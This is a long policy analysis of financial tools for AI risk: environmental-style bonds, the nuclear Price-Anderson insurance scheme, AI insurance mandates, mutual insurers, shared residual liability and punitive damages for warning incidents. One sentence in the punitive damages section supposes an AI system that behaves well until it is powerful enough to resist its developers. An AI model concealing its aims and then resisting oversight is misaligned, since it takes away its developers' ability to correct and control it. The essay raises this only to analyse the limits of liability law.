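Moral hazard can affect whoever holds the bond as well as whoever posts it. An employer who keeps a worker's forfeited bond could gain by falsely accusing the worker of shirking. A government agency that kept an AI developer's forfeited bond might likewise be too quick to blame the developer. Paying the money to victims and letting an independent panel decide whether the bond is forfeited would reduce the temptation.

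Wyoming had the opposite problem. It hesitated to enforce its rules against a company it wanted to keep in business. A government that relied on a developer's models for defence might be even more reluctant to take the developer's bond.

The facts would be harder to establish for AI than for mining. An inspector can see whether a company has replanted a hillside, but experts might argue for years about whether an AI model caused a blackout or merely helped hackers who would have succeeded anyway. A bond would at least keep the money secure until the dispute was settled.

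It is also unclear when a developer should get its money back. A coal company has to show that its new vegetation has survived for five years, or ten in dry areas. A developer that withdraws a model from its own service still cannot recall copies that people have downloaded or stolen.

A bond could face legal restrictions if the developer had to forfeit far more than the harm it had done. Courts often refuse to enforce contract terms they regard as penalties, so such a bond would probably need a clear basis in statute.

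### How much money would a useful bond tie up?

The $5bn bond in the running example was far too small to make the developer take the $300m precaution. How large the bond would need to be depends on what triggers forfeiture. The table assumes that the bond is all the developer has at stake and that tying up money costs 5% a year. The last row also assumes that inspectors have a 50% chance each year of catching a developer that skips the precaution.

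| The developer forfeits the bond if | Smallest bond that works | Yearly cost of tying up the money |
|---|---|---|
| An accident happens, however careful it was | $60bn | $3bn |
| An accident happens and it had skipped the precaution | $30bn | $1.5bn |
| Inspectors find that it skipped the precaution, accident or not | $600m | $30m |

At 5%, a $60bn bond would cost the developer $3bn a year, three times the expected harm from the accident without the precaution ($1bn a year). Much of this is a cost to the developer but not to society, because the government could invest the money in the meantime. The developer's cost may also be below 5% of the bond. In *Environmental Bonds and the Incentive to Research in Activities*, Perrings counts only the gap between what the company could earn on the money elsewhere and the interest the regulator pays on it. If those rates were 8% and 5%, the bond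 would cost $1.8bn a year.

Even so, few developers could post $60bn. It would take almost half of the cash Anthropic had in October 2026 and exclude smaller start-ups. A surety is unlikely to help much. Trout estimated that a company could buy at most $20bn of liability cover, and a surety would want collateral for a promise anywhere near that size. Outside investors might put up some of the money instead.

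The much smaller bond in the last row resembles the ones that worked in Texas. Producers there guaranteed a specific job, plugging wells, and this appears to have prevented a larger harm. An AI developer could guarantee that it will monitor its agents, protect its model weights or report incidents. This works only if regulators know which precautions matter and can check that developers take them. The bond would also give developers no incentive to guard against dangers that the listed duties don't cover. For a company as rich as Anthropic, an ordinary fine of $600m would deter just as well. The bond is more useful against a start-up or a subsidiary that might have run out of money by the time it was fined.

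### Hedging the bond

A developer could also try to hedge a bond, for example by borrowing the $60bn with a non-recourse loan secured only on the bond. An AI rule would need to ban such loans, as the American five per cent rule bans them for a sponsor's stake.

In *Can environmental bonds manage policy-induced risks?*, Smith (2022) proposes combining bonds with futures markets, where people could trade contracts linked to the bond's outcome. Smith argues that these markets would make bonds cheaper to post, spread the risk and give private traders a reason to help enforce the rules. Like any other hedge, though, these contracts would weaken the developer's incentive to be careful unless their price changed with the developer's conduct.

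A bond whose forfeiture depends on the developer's conduct would be much harder to hedge. Anyone who promised to reimburse a developer caught skipping precautions would encourage it to skip them, and so could expect to pay.

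## Nuclear power: compulsory cover and shared assessments

A bond large enough to cover a catastrophe ties up money that the company will probably never forfeit. American nuclear operators avoid that cost by each promising to contribute after an accident, no matter which operator caused it. Congress added this requirement in 1975, when it amended the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. No accident has yet been large enough to trigger the shared payments.

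### Who pays for a reactor accident

Operators must buy as much liability insurance as private insurers will sell, currently $500m per site. NEI (2026), the industry's trade association, counts 94 reactors at 54 sites.

If an accident causes more than $500m of damage to the public, the owners of all large reactors share the rest through an assessment, which the law calls a retrospective premium. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the maximum assessment at $158m per reactor, plus a 5% surcharge if that is not enough, for a total of $165.9m. Ninety-five reactors take part, including a closed one in California, so the assessments could raise about $15.8bn. The site's own $500m policy brings the total to $16.3bn.

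The industry's liability stops there. Congress would decide whether to pay victims more, and the Act does not specify where that money would come from.

| Damage to the public from one reactor | The site's insurance pays | All operators pay | Left for Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| $71m (Three Mile Island, 1979) | $71m | Nothing | Nothing |
| $10bn | $500m | $9.5bn, or $100m per reactor | Nothing |
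| $90bn (similar to Fukushima, 2011) | $500m | $15.8bn | $73.7bn |

Three reactors released radiation at Fukushima. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the liability limit for a similar American accident would rise to $47.8bn, because the assessment would apply once for each reactor.

Operators do not have to pay more than $24.7m per reactor in any year. This protects their finances, but a full assessment would take almost seven years to collect, so some victims might wait that long for compensation.

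### Sending every claim to the operator's cover

The operator's cover pays for a reactor accident even if the designer or a firm that repaired a pump was at fault. This arrangement is called channelling. Victims can still sue a supplier, but the operator's policy covers the supplier too, whereas ordinary insurance policies exclude nuclear accidents. After a severe release, operators and insurers give up most of their legal defences, so victims need only prove that the radiation caused their harm.

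Channelling saves victims from working out whom to sue. It also stops dozens of suppliers from each buying cover for the same accident, which would leave less cover available to the operator. Trout finds that insurance improves safety most when the law concentrates liability this way. But a careless supplier owes the public nothing, so the operator has to insist on good work through its contracts and inspections.

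The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes how insurers handled claims after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Insurers had money ready for evacuees by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. They asked families to return any unspent money, and got several thousand dollars back. They also paid lost wages to more than 600 individuals and families, and later settled a class action over economic losses.

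The last lawsuit ended in 2003. Of the $71m total, $42m went on claims and $29m on expenses, according to a draft report to Congress approved by the NRC's chairman (Hanson, 2021, *Notation Vote Response Sheet*). Insurers had $140m available for the site at the time, so other operators paid nothing.

### Why operators have a reason to watch each other

Sharing the bill gives each operator very little reason to be careful at its own plant. Suppose 95 firms, each running one risky project, agreed to split the $100bn loss in the running example equally. A firm whose project caused the accident would lose only about $1.05bn. The $300m precaution would save that firm about $5m a year, so the firm would skip it. As a group, the 95 firms would want the firm to take the precaution, because it would save them $500m a year in total.

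Each firm is also much more likely to pay for another firm's accident than for its own. If all reactors are equally risky, the ratio is 94 to one for an operator with one reactor. Large owners have more at stake. Constellation, the biggest, estimates its share of a full assessment at about $3.5bn, or 22% of the total, in *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its 2025 accounts.

The industry monitors its plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which operators founded in 1979, after Three Mile Island. INPO's teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect each plant roughly every two years. INPO rates the plants and shares the results with the operators' chief executives, so a poor rating embarrasses a manager in front of people who understand what it means.

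This probably had more to do with public opinion than with the assessment, which had existed for four years before the operators founded INPO and was at first only $5m per reactor. In 1979, one company's accident turned the public against all the operators. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

Operators also insure each other's property through a mutual called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). The NRC requires them to carry at least $1.06bn of cover per site for stabilising and decontaminating a damaged reactor. The clean-up at Three Mile Island cost about $973m, nearly 14 times as much as the liability claims. If NEIL had heavy losses, it could charge Constellation up to $297m a year in extra premiums. It has not done so since it was formed in 1973, and in good years it returns money to its members. NEIL considers INPO's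 ratings when it sets premiums, which gives operators a financial reason to care about those ratings.

### Could an operator avoid paying?

An operator must join the scheme to get a licence for a large reactor, and it can't reduce its share by proving that it was careful. It would struggle to insure against the assessment, because the Act already makes operators buy all the liability cover that private insurers offer. But a utility whose state regulator sets prices according to its costs might be able to recover the assessment from its customers.

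Collecting the deferred premiums is less certain. The NRC's *Licensee guarantees of payment of deferred premiums* lists the guarantees an operator may use, such as a surety bond, a letter of credit, government securities held in escrow or financial statements showing that the operator has enough cash. It also allows any other guarantee that the NRC approves.

Most operators came to rely on that last option. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), the power company Entergy asked the NRC in the late 1990s to accept a "bond for payment of retrospective premiums". The NRC agreed, and then accepted the same document from everyone. Despite its name, this bond is closer to a coal company's self-bond than to a surety bond, because it is only the operator's own promise to pay American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), the pool of insurance companies that sells the primary policies and would collect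 the assessments.

If operators defaulted, ANI would advance up to $30m for one accident and try to recover it later. That is little more than the most one reactor would pay in a year. According to FindLaw's *Commission guarantee and reimbursement agreements*, the NRC's agreements with operators also provide for the government to pay missing premiums and then reclaim the money. Taxpayers would therefore bear much of the loss if several operators failed.

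Holding reactors in separate companies could make such failures more likely. By 2004, limited-liability companies held the licences for 31 of the 103 operating reactors. *Financial Insecurity* (Schlissel, Peterson and Biewald, 2002), a report for two campaign groups, warned that a parent company could put such a subsidiary into bankruptcy and walk away. It recommended that operators back the assessment with surety bonds or letters of credit.

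ANI had already dealt with part of this problem. It requires a limited-liability company to provide a letter in which its parent, or another affiliate with enough assets, promises to pay the assessment if the company doesn't. ANI has good reason to ask for this because it might have to cover a default. The NRC did not require the letters or check in depth whether operators could pay. Its officials reasoned that a company able to run and eventually dismantle a reactor could probably afford the assessment too.

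GAO did not test that claim. The letters make it much harder for a parent to avoid paying, but they help only to the extent that the parent is able to pay. A severe accident might also lead the NRC to close similar reactors, cutting their owners' income just as the assessments fell due.

A company can avoid the assessment by building smaller reactors, because the Act exempts those below 100 megawatts. NuScale has designed a plant with up to six reactors of 77 megawatts each. Under the rules in force in early 2025, the plant would need only one policy, of at most $74m, and the government would pay for further damage up to a total of $560m. The operator of a single reactor with the same output as the plant would owe up to $165.9m after an accident anywhere in the country. The NRC has been studying whether to require more cover for small reactors.

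### What the insurers' premiums reward

In 2025 ANI charged an average of about $1.1m a year for a site with one reactor. It bases the premium on the reactor's type, size, location, containment and operating history. Size and location usually matter most, because a large reactor near a city could do more damage. An operator can do little to change either after building the plant.

The operating history is more useful for safety. ANI compares each reactor's radioactive releases, regulatory record and abnormal events with those of the other reactors it insures, and raises or lowers the premium accordingly. Its engineers also inspect the plants.

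ANI sets aside about three-quarters of each premium to pay claims, and after ten years returns part of what is left. In 2018 operators got back 92% of the money ANI had set aside in 2008. But the refund depends on claims across the whole industry, so an operator's own care has little effect on the refund it gets.

The potential savings on premiums are also small. If an excellent record halved the premium at a one-reactor site, the operator would save about $550,000 a year. A 1,000-megawatt reactor earns more than that in a day if electricity sells for $40 per megawatt-hour. The NRC can suspend a plant's licence, and shutdowns can be long. Both reactors at the South Texas plant were out of service for a year from February 1993, according to Schlissel and colleagues. At the same electricity price, a year's closure would cost a 1,000-megawatt reactor about $350m in sales.

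So the regulator has had much more power over operators than their liability insurer has. ANI also uses the NRC's findings to set its premiums, so some of its influence comes from the regulator's work. Insurance clearly provided quick compensation after Three Mile Island. Its effect on safety is very hard to measure, because every American plant has had the same regulator and the same liability insurer, and the NRC tightened its rules just as INPO began its inspections. Researchers could compare Michigan's fuel tanks with those in neighbouring states, but they have no similar comparison group for nuclear plants.

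### Is the cap a fair price or a subsidy?

Supporters of the liability cap believe that reactors, and insurance cover for them, depend on it. Private companies would not risk unlimited claims in the 1950s, and the industry still considers the cap essential for building new plants. Insurers say it encourages them to offer as much cover as they can.

The cap may also reduce victims' compensation less than it seems to. Without the Act, a company with $2bn could pay them at most that plus whatever insurance it had bought, whereas under the Act they can claim up to $16.3bn. Japan did not cap its operators' liability, but the damage from Fukushima was so large that the government still had to intervene financially.

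Opponents call the cap a subsidy, and it does work like a hedge. If American operators had to share the whole cost of a $90bn accident, they would owe about $940m per reactor. The cap reduces that to $166m, removing more than four-fifths of their financial reason to prevent an accident of that size at each other's plants. They pay nothing for this protection, so its price can't rise when they are careless.

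Congress went further for the contractors that run the Department of Energy's nuclear sites. The department may indemnify them for their entire liability, currently up to $16.6bn per accident. To replace some of the lost deterrence, the law allows fines for breaking safety rules, and criminal penalties for employees and directors who break them knowingly and wilfully.

Economists disagree about how much the cap is worth to reactor owners. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, estimated about $22m per reactor a year under the limits that Congress set in 1988. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) corrected the calculation and got about $2.3m. The Congressional Budget Office's *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008) put it at about $600,000. For today's 94 reactors, these figures imply a subsidy of $56m to $2.1bn a year, before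 adjusting for inflation.

The range is so wide because nobody knows how likely the worst accidents are. The draft that Hanson approved gives a 5% chance of core damage over ten years, apparently for all American reactors together. If one in ten of those accidents did $90bn of damage, the part above the cap would be worth about $390,000 per reactor a year, or $3.9m if all of them did. The Three Mile Island accident damaged the reactor's core but cost insurers only $71m, so the lower figure seems more plausible.

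A rare accident is worth preventing because the possible loss is large, so even a small subsidy can weaken the incentive to prevent it. But for a company with one reactor, the cap probably matters less than the loss of the reactor.

### How AI differs from nuclear power

An AI version of this system would lack several conditions that help it work in nuclear power. Inspectors can visit all 54 nuclear sites. Most reactors use one of two basic designs and run for decades, so a lesson from one plant often applies to many others for years. AI developers, by contrast, change their models every few months, and customers use each model in thousands of different ways.

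Nuclear insurers also have more than sixty years of operating records, but there have been too few losses to calculate the chance of a catastrophe from them, so insurers rely largely on judgement. An insurer covering AI catastrophes would have even less evidence.

Although the nuclear industry moves slowly, the NRC advised Congress in 2021 to extend the Price-Anderson Act for ten years instead of the usual twenty, mainly because companies were starting to deploy new types of reactor (Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021)). Congress extended it for forty years, to 2065.

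Peer inspection may be the hardest part to copy. When INPO began, most American utilities had regional monopolies, so they lost little by showing a visiting engineer how they ran a plant. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers, and an inspector from a rival might learn how to build better models as well as safer ones.

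## Insurance mandates, mutual insurers and shared liability for AI developers

Several proposals for AI adapt parts of the nuclear liability system, in which operators buy insurance and share the cost of damage that exceeds it. The main difficulty for these proposals is uncompensable harm, or damage beyond what the developer and its insurers could pay. In an essay for the magazine Noema, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, so the developer would have no financial reason to care whether the system killed one million people or two million.

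### A broad mandate or a narrow one

Trout compares two ways to make AI companies buy liability insurance:

| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy cover | Many developers and the businesses that use their models | A few developers of the most advanced models |
| Harms covered | A wide variety, including small and frequent accidents | Specific catastrophes |
| Minimum cover | About $100m | About $2bn or more |
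| Exclusions | Many allowed | None for infrastructure failure, for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm, or for widespread failures of AI agents |
| Acceptable insurers | Almost any, including captives | Only highly rated insurers, and no pure captives |

Trout expects the broad mandate to achieve very little, because insurers would compete for the new business by keeping prices low and would learn about the risk only as claims came in. They would exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed. They would also have many small customers and little reason to inspect any of them closely. People in the industry told Trout that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies above about $100m.

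An insurer that could lose $2bn on one developer can't wait for claims to learn what might go wrong. Trout thinks the insurer would have to work out in advance how a catastrophe might happen and watch the developer for signs of it.

The narrow mandate could fail because insurers may not sell the required cover. After talking to insurers, Trout concludes that a few might offer a developer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the policy limit. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit. At Trout's rates, a $300m policy would cost $18m to $30m a year. Trout expects the market to fail for limits much above $500m. If no insurer would sell the required cover, the mandate could halt AI development.

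Trout proposes encouraging developers to form a mutual, and threatening them with a joint underwriting association if they don't. In such an association, insurers jointly sell cover that none of them would sell alone, as they do for nuclear plants. Trout expects an association to charge more than a mutual, which returns surpluses to its members, and to do less to prevent accidents.

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that helps insurers price AI risk and would probably gain customers from a mandate. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) says that the company did not pay for the research, which came before the job.

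### Why captives would defeat the mandate

Anthropic had $131bn in October 2026, so it could meet a $2bn requirement by moving 1.5% of that money into a pure captive, an insurer that covers only its owner. Anthropic's net exposure would stay the same.

The premium would also no longer discourage carelessness. An extra $100m charged by an outside insurer leaves a careless developer $100m poorer, but if a captive charges it, the money stays in the group and the owner can take it back later as profit. A captive is also unlikely to refuse cover to the company that appoints its managers. Trout points out that it has little reason to worry about its credit rating either, because it sells to nobody else.

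Captives would hurt smaller developers as well. Trout expects the largest companies to use them whenever the law allows, as Google and Microsoft already do for other risks. A mutual would then lose the members best able to fund it, and start-ups would have to buy scarce cover at very high prices.

A ban on captives would need to cover an arrangement called fronting. A highly rated insurer sells the developer a $2bn policy, then pays the developer's captive to take over the whole risk. The developer has a policy from an outside insurer, but that insurer loses money only if the captive can't pay. To prevent this, the law could make the insurer keep a minimum share of the risk and forbid it from passing that share back to the developer.

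### What $2bn of cover can change

In the running example, a strictly liable developer takes the $300m precaution only if it stands to lose more than $60bn. A $2bn policy is far below that. The precaution would cut a fair premium for the policy from $20m a year to $10m, saving the developer only $10m a year.

Actual premiums might be much higher than that. At 10% of the limit, the policy would cost $200m a year, most of it a charge for uncertainty. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that this charge would act as a tax on opacity, since developers could reduce it by making their systems easier to evaluate. Suppose, generously, that taking the precaution halved the $200m premium. The developer's total yearly saving would then depend on how much of its own money was also at stake:

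| Developer's own money at stake | Saving without insurance | Saving with a fair premium | Saving if a $200m premium halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20bn | $100m | $110m | $200m |
| $50bn | $250m | $260m | $350m |

Only the developer with $50bn would take the precaution, and only at the inflated premium, so the mandate would have to work mainly through monitoring. If the law forbids a developer to operate without cover, an insurer can demand a precaution and cancel the policy if the developer refuses. By refusing, the developer would risk its whole business, as a nuclear operator does when it risks losing its licence.

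It is less clear that the insurer would use this power to require expensive precautions. The $300m precaution would reduce its expected claims by only $10m a year. Both companies would gain if the developer paid $100m in extra premium to skip it, but the accident's potential victims would be worse off. The government could prevent such bargains by writing the most important precautions into the mandate, but it would need to know which ones they were.

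Monitoring seems more promising for cheap precautions. Trout thinks AI developers neglect catastrophes partly because their founders are overconfident and their companies are young. If so, a developer with $20bn may be skipping some precautions that cost $50m and would save it $100m. An insurer could correct that mistake by requiring those precautions, without offering a large discount.

### A mutual insurer owned by its rivals

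In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Trout, Kvist and Dattani propose a mutual insurer for the leading developers. (Kvist and Dattani co-founded the company Trout works for.) The mutual would enforce safety standards, organise peer reviews of incidents and pool safety research. They argue that courts are too slow for this work, and that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers, not in expert investigations of what went wrong.

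A mutual needs capital before it can promise to pay anyone. Suppose five equal developers put in $400m each, so that it can pay up to $2bn for one accident. If a member then causes the $100bn accident, the mutual pays out everything it has, and the other four members lose $1.6bn between them. Any members still in business have to put in more money before they have cover again.

The case for a single insurer comes partly from fire insurance. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by the same three writers, describes the Philadelphia Contributionship, a fire mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752. The mutual encouraged people to build in brick and helped improve firefighting equipment. Building a house in brick also protects the neighbours, so an insurer that covers the whole street gains more from it than the owner does.

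Safety research has the same property. Suppose a project costing $30m a year would halve the risk at all five developers, each of which has $2bn of cover. An insurer covering only one of them would save $10m a year in expected claims and so would not fund the project, but a mutual covering all five would save $50m and would fund it.

Members' reasons for being strict with one another are less clear. Each would pay a fifth of a rival's covered losses, but halving the risk at one developer would save the other four only $8m a year between them. They would have much more to lose if an accident turned the public against AI. A similar fear led nuclear operators to inspect each other's plants, but most of them were not competing for customers.

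Trout replies that a mutual would be independent enough to act because no single member would control its board. That would stop one developer from excusing itself, but all five could still agree to be lenient with each other. Directors from outside the industry would help prevent this, as would Trout's requirement of a high credit rating, since a mutual that charged too little for coverage would probably lose its rating.

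Under negligence, courts often judge a company by comparing its precautions with those of the rest of its industry. Trout warns that an insurer covering the whole industry could therefore reduce its claims by keeping safety standards low. Under strict liability, the insurer would gain nothing by doing this, because its members would owe damages regardless of how their precautions compared with everyone else's.

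Members could also use overly strict safety rules to hold back a rival. Federal law exempts insurers from much of antitrust law but not from the rules against boycotts, so Trout says the mutual could not arbitrarily exclude a developer. It would presumably need good evidence to expel a careless developer, so expulsion, its strongest threat, would take longer to carry out.

Rival companies can own a mutual insurer together. Friedman points out that many of the largest American law firms do this, although they compete for the same clients. Friedman suggests that a mutual owned by AI companies could offer basic cover to members that meet minimum standards and sell more cover to those that take further precautions.

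Even so, the mutual would need deductibles for ordinary accidents. If it paid the whole cost of a $1bn accident, the member at fault would lose only $200m through its share of the mutual. Halving the risk of such accidents would then be worth only a fifth as much to that member as it would if the member paid the full cost itself.

### Making rivals pay what one developer cannot

Friedman's own proposal is shared residual liability, under which all the other frontier developers would owe any damages that the developer at fault could not pay. Friedman models this on state guaranty associations, which make other insurers cover a failed insurer's claims. In the basic version, unlike in the nuclear scheme, the developer at fault would have to use up all its assets before the others paid.

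Suppose there are six developers with $20bn each, and one causes the $100bn accident:

| | Loss in the accident | Yearly saving if the developer at fault had halved its risk |
|---|---|---|
| Developer at fault | $20bn | $100m |
| Each of the other five | $16bn | $80m |
| All six together | $100bn | $500m |

Under the scheme, a developer acting alone would still save only $100m by spending $300m, so its decision does not change. But the six developers now have a reason to agree that they will all take the precaution. Each would then spend $300m and save $100m on its own accidents and $400m on its rivals', a total of $500m.

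Each developer would do better still by cheating while the other five kept the deal, because it would save the $300m and lose only $100m. The deal therefore depends on inspections, which every developer would prefer somebody else to pay for. This free-riding should be easier to overcome among six companies than among dozens of nuclear operators, and it is also easier for six companies to notice which of them has stopped contributing.

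Friedman would divide the bill according to each developer's riskiness, estimated from measures such as its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. These measures are easy to check, but they mostly reflect a developer's size. A developer that took the $300m precaution and stayed the same size would still owe the same share.

Poor firms cause a different problem. A start-up with $1bn would save only $5m a year by halving its risk of an accident. If it caused the accident, its rivals would owe $99bn, but if a rival caused one, it could contribute at most $1bn. The rich developers would guarantee a company that had little reason to listen to them. They would probably ask the government to set a minimum capital requirement, which would protect them from reckless newcomers and also from competition.

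The developers might also collude in ways that hurt the public. A meeting about delaying a dangerous model could easily turn to delaying all models and raising prices. Friedman expects genuine safety agreements to be legal under antitrust law but suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. Exempting only agreements that the companies had filed with a regulator would be safer.

After an accident, the other developers would owe part of any damages, so they would have a financial reason to keep quiet about what they learned from inspecting the company at fault.

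A developer at fault has as much of its own money at stake as possible if rivals pay only once that money runs out. Friedman calls this probably the cleanest way to limit moral hazard, but thinks it may not be best for AI, because a bankrupt developer's staff and models might end up with someone less scrupulous. Friedman therefore also considers having rivals pay sooner, but this can weaken the developer's incentive to take precautions. If rivals started paying once damages passed $20bn, the precaution would save a developer with $100bn only $100m a year instead of $500m, so the developer would skip it. To restore the incentive, Friedman proposes treating the rivals' payments as loans that the developer must repay.

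Friedman adds that any remaining moral hazard would at least fall on the industry instead of the public, and would give rivals more reason to watch each other. That is true only if developers can't pass their losses on. A developer that had bet against a rival's shares would gain when the rival caused a catastrophe, and the gain would offset some of the developer's own $16bn bill. The scheme would therefore need its own ban on hedging. Friedman acknowledges that it would also achieve little if courts rarely held the original developer liable.

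### Punitive damages for warning incidents

Weil would have courts charge developers for uncompensable harm before it happens. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network and does $5m of damage before engineers stop it. A court would award the hospital $5m plus punitive damages for the catastrophe the same failure could have caused. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil says the aim is to make the amount developers expect to pay roughly equal to the harm they expect to cause.

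In simplified form,

punitive damages per incident = expected uncompensable harm per year ÷ warning incidents per year

A developer with $60bn could not pay $40bn of the harm from a $100bn accident. If the accident has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected uncompensable harm is $400m a year. If the developer has one warning incident every two years, the court should add $800m to the damages each time.

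Now suppose the $300m precaution halves both the chance of the catastrophe and the number of warning incidents. The developer saves $300m a year in expected liability for the catastrophe and $200m in punitive damages. The total of $500m equals the full benefit to society and exceeds the cost of the precaution, so the developer takes it. A developer with only $20bn would face a punitive award of $1.6bn per incident, which it could still pay, and would also save $500m in total.

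The calculation assumes that the risks of warning incidents and catastrophes fall together. A developer might instead spend $50m on a filter that halved the number of warning incidents and did nothing about the catastrophe. If courts kept awarding $800m, the filter would save the developer $200m a year. A fully informed court would double the award to $1.6bn as incidents became rarer, but real courts would struggle to know that they should. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that developers might do this and replies that the formula should give heavy weight to how closely each kind of incident is linked to the larger risk.

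Courts would also have to hear about the incidents. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* finds that the public has learned of recent incidents only from independent research and disclosures by AI firms, hacked companies and government evaluators. California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation.

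The prospect of an $800m award would give developers another reason to keep incidents quiet. If half of all incidents stayed secret, the award for each of the others would have to be $1.6bn, which would make secrecy even more tempting. So the proposal needs a strict reporting duty, and the penalty for hiding an incident has to be larger than the award a developer would face for admitting it.

American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. An $800m punitive award on top of $5m in compensation would be 160 times as large. The Court has sometimes considered the harm that a defendant's conduct could have caused, which helps Weil, but basing an award mainly on a catastrophe that never happened would go much further.

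Some dangers may come without warning. An AI system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to resist its developers would not first cause small incidents for courts to punish. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil concedes that risks of this kind are hard to address through liability.

### Insurers instead of hired auditors

For smaller harms, Weil wants compulsory insurance. Several bills instead provide for developers to hire licensed private auditors. The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to do so. Weil objects that auditors who depend on developers for business will tend to be lenient, as credit rating agencies were before 2008, whereas an insurer that is too lenient has to pay claims.

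Weil doesn't expect insurance premiums to reflect the worst catastrophes. An insurer that would go bankrupt after one of these very unlikely disasters has no more to lose from it than an auditor does. So Weil would also make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false assessments and keep some public oversight.

Weil also replies that many precautions reduce both kinds of harm. Better security against model theft and closer monitoring of agents would prevent ordinary losses as well as catastrophes. The Hugging Face breach supports this, since it involved weakened safeguards and a failure of containment. But an insurer would pay for such measures only up to the amount they saved it in claims, and those savings may be much less than the measures' value to everyone else.

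California's ban on insuring punitive damages would help Weil's other proposal, as long as developers couldn't get around it.

### What happened with cyber insurance

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that insurers would make AI much safer, because similar hopes for cyber insurance were largely unmet. In 2012, the Department of Homeland Security convened experts to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped that insurers would find out which security measures worked and give discounts to companies that used them.

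Cyber insurers had trouble from the start. Companies did not have to report most attacks, so insurers had little data, and hackers kept changing their methods. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

Cyber insurers also couldn't easily tell which customers were careful. Most relied on questionnaires, and a company could answer one honestly and still be insecure. Schwarcz and Wolff's *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (2025) gives the example of a company that uses multi-factor authentication but forgets to turn it on for some old accounts. Insurers mostly set premiums by revenue and industry, so better security did not make cover cheaper. An insurer that insisted on a proper inspection risked losing the customer to a competitor.

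Some insurers even made it harder to learn from attacks, because the lawyers they provided sometimes kept investigators' findings out of the records so that victims could not use them in court. Schwarcz and Wolff expect that AI insurers will also help customers avoid liability without making their systems safer.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on some basic requirements, including multi-factor authentication. AI may also be easier to test than other new technologies because an insurer can cheaply attack a working model, unlike a working nuclear reactor, to see how it responds.

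Trout also argues that insurers have priced cyber risk well overall. In 2017, their claims came to only 32.4% of premiums, even though the NotPetya attack that year cost insurers about $3bn. But an insurer can profit by charging the right average price without charging careful customers less. Trout admits this but argues that even crude premiums would discourage developers from deploying AI too widely, because premiums would rise with the size of the business. That could reduce accidents, but a developer that had decided how much to deploy would still save nothing by taking the precaution.

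The two sides largely agree about the lawyers. Trout wants laws that require companies to disclose incidents and make developers liable without proof of fault, so that insurers gain less from hiding mistakes. American states made employers liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Trout gives insurers' inspectors much of the credit, though their effect is hard to separate from that of improvements in machinery.

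Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have the government require audits, tests and incident reports directly, though they accept that regulators would face many of the same difficulties as insurers. The evidence from cyber insurance counts quite strongly against relying on premium discounts, especially where insurers compete for customers. It counts less strongly against Trout's narrow mandate, under which a single specialised insurer could demand inspections without losing customers to a cheaper rival.

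### Pricing disasters that haven't happened

Insurers tend to do badly when they have not thought of a risk at all. Trout notes that life insurers had included pandemics in their models and coped fairly well with the coronavirus pandemic. Business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns, and some lost heavily on policies they believed excluded pandemics.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find such gaps for AI. Analysts would systematically invent and refine catastrophic scenarios, then estimate how likely and how expensive each would be. This is meant to counter the habit of inferring future dangers only from past ones.

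The government shares insurers' losses from large terrorist attacks, and the Treasury has collected data from insurers since 2016, according to AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, an essay by Carpenter. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail, such as one on data centres, and asks insurers how much they would lose. Carpenter wants a similar exercise for AI disasters.

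The exercise would be inexpensive, and regulators could learn from it which losses nobody had insured. But an insurer that has excluded AI from its policies could truthfully answer that it would lose nothing. And an insurer that misjudges a hypothetical disaster loses money only if it also sells cover based on that estimate. Carpenter's proposal would therefore work better alongside a mandate than as a substitute for one.

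### Extinction and payment in advance

A payment due after human extinction cannot deter a developer from risking extinction, because the developer's shareholders would already have lost everything, including their lives. Insurance, mutual insurers and shared liability therefore cannot directly deter developers from taking that risk. They could still help indirectly if the precautions that prevent smaller catastrophes also make extinction less likely.

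Developers could be charged for extinction risk in advance, when the money can still be collected. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory programme in which the government would cover disasters that private insurers won't, and charge developers premiums based on their risk. Trout acknowledges that the government could not pay for extinction either, so for that risk the premium would really be a tax, which a developer could reduce by becoming safer. The government could spend the money on safety research.

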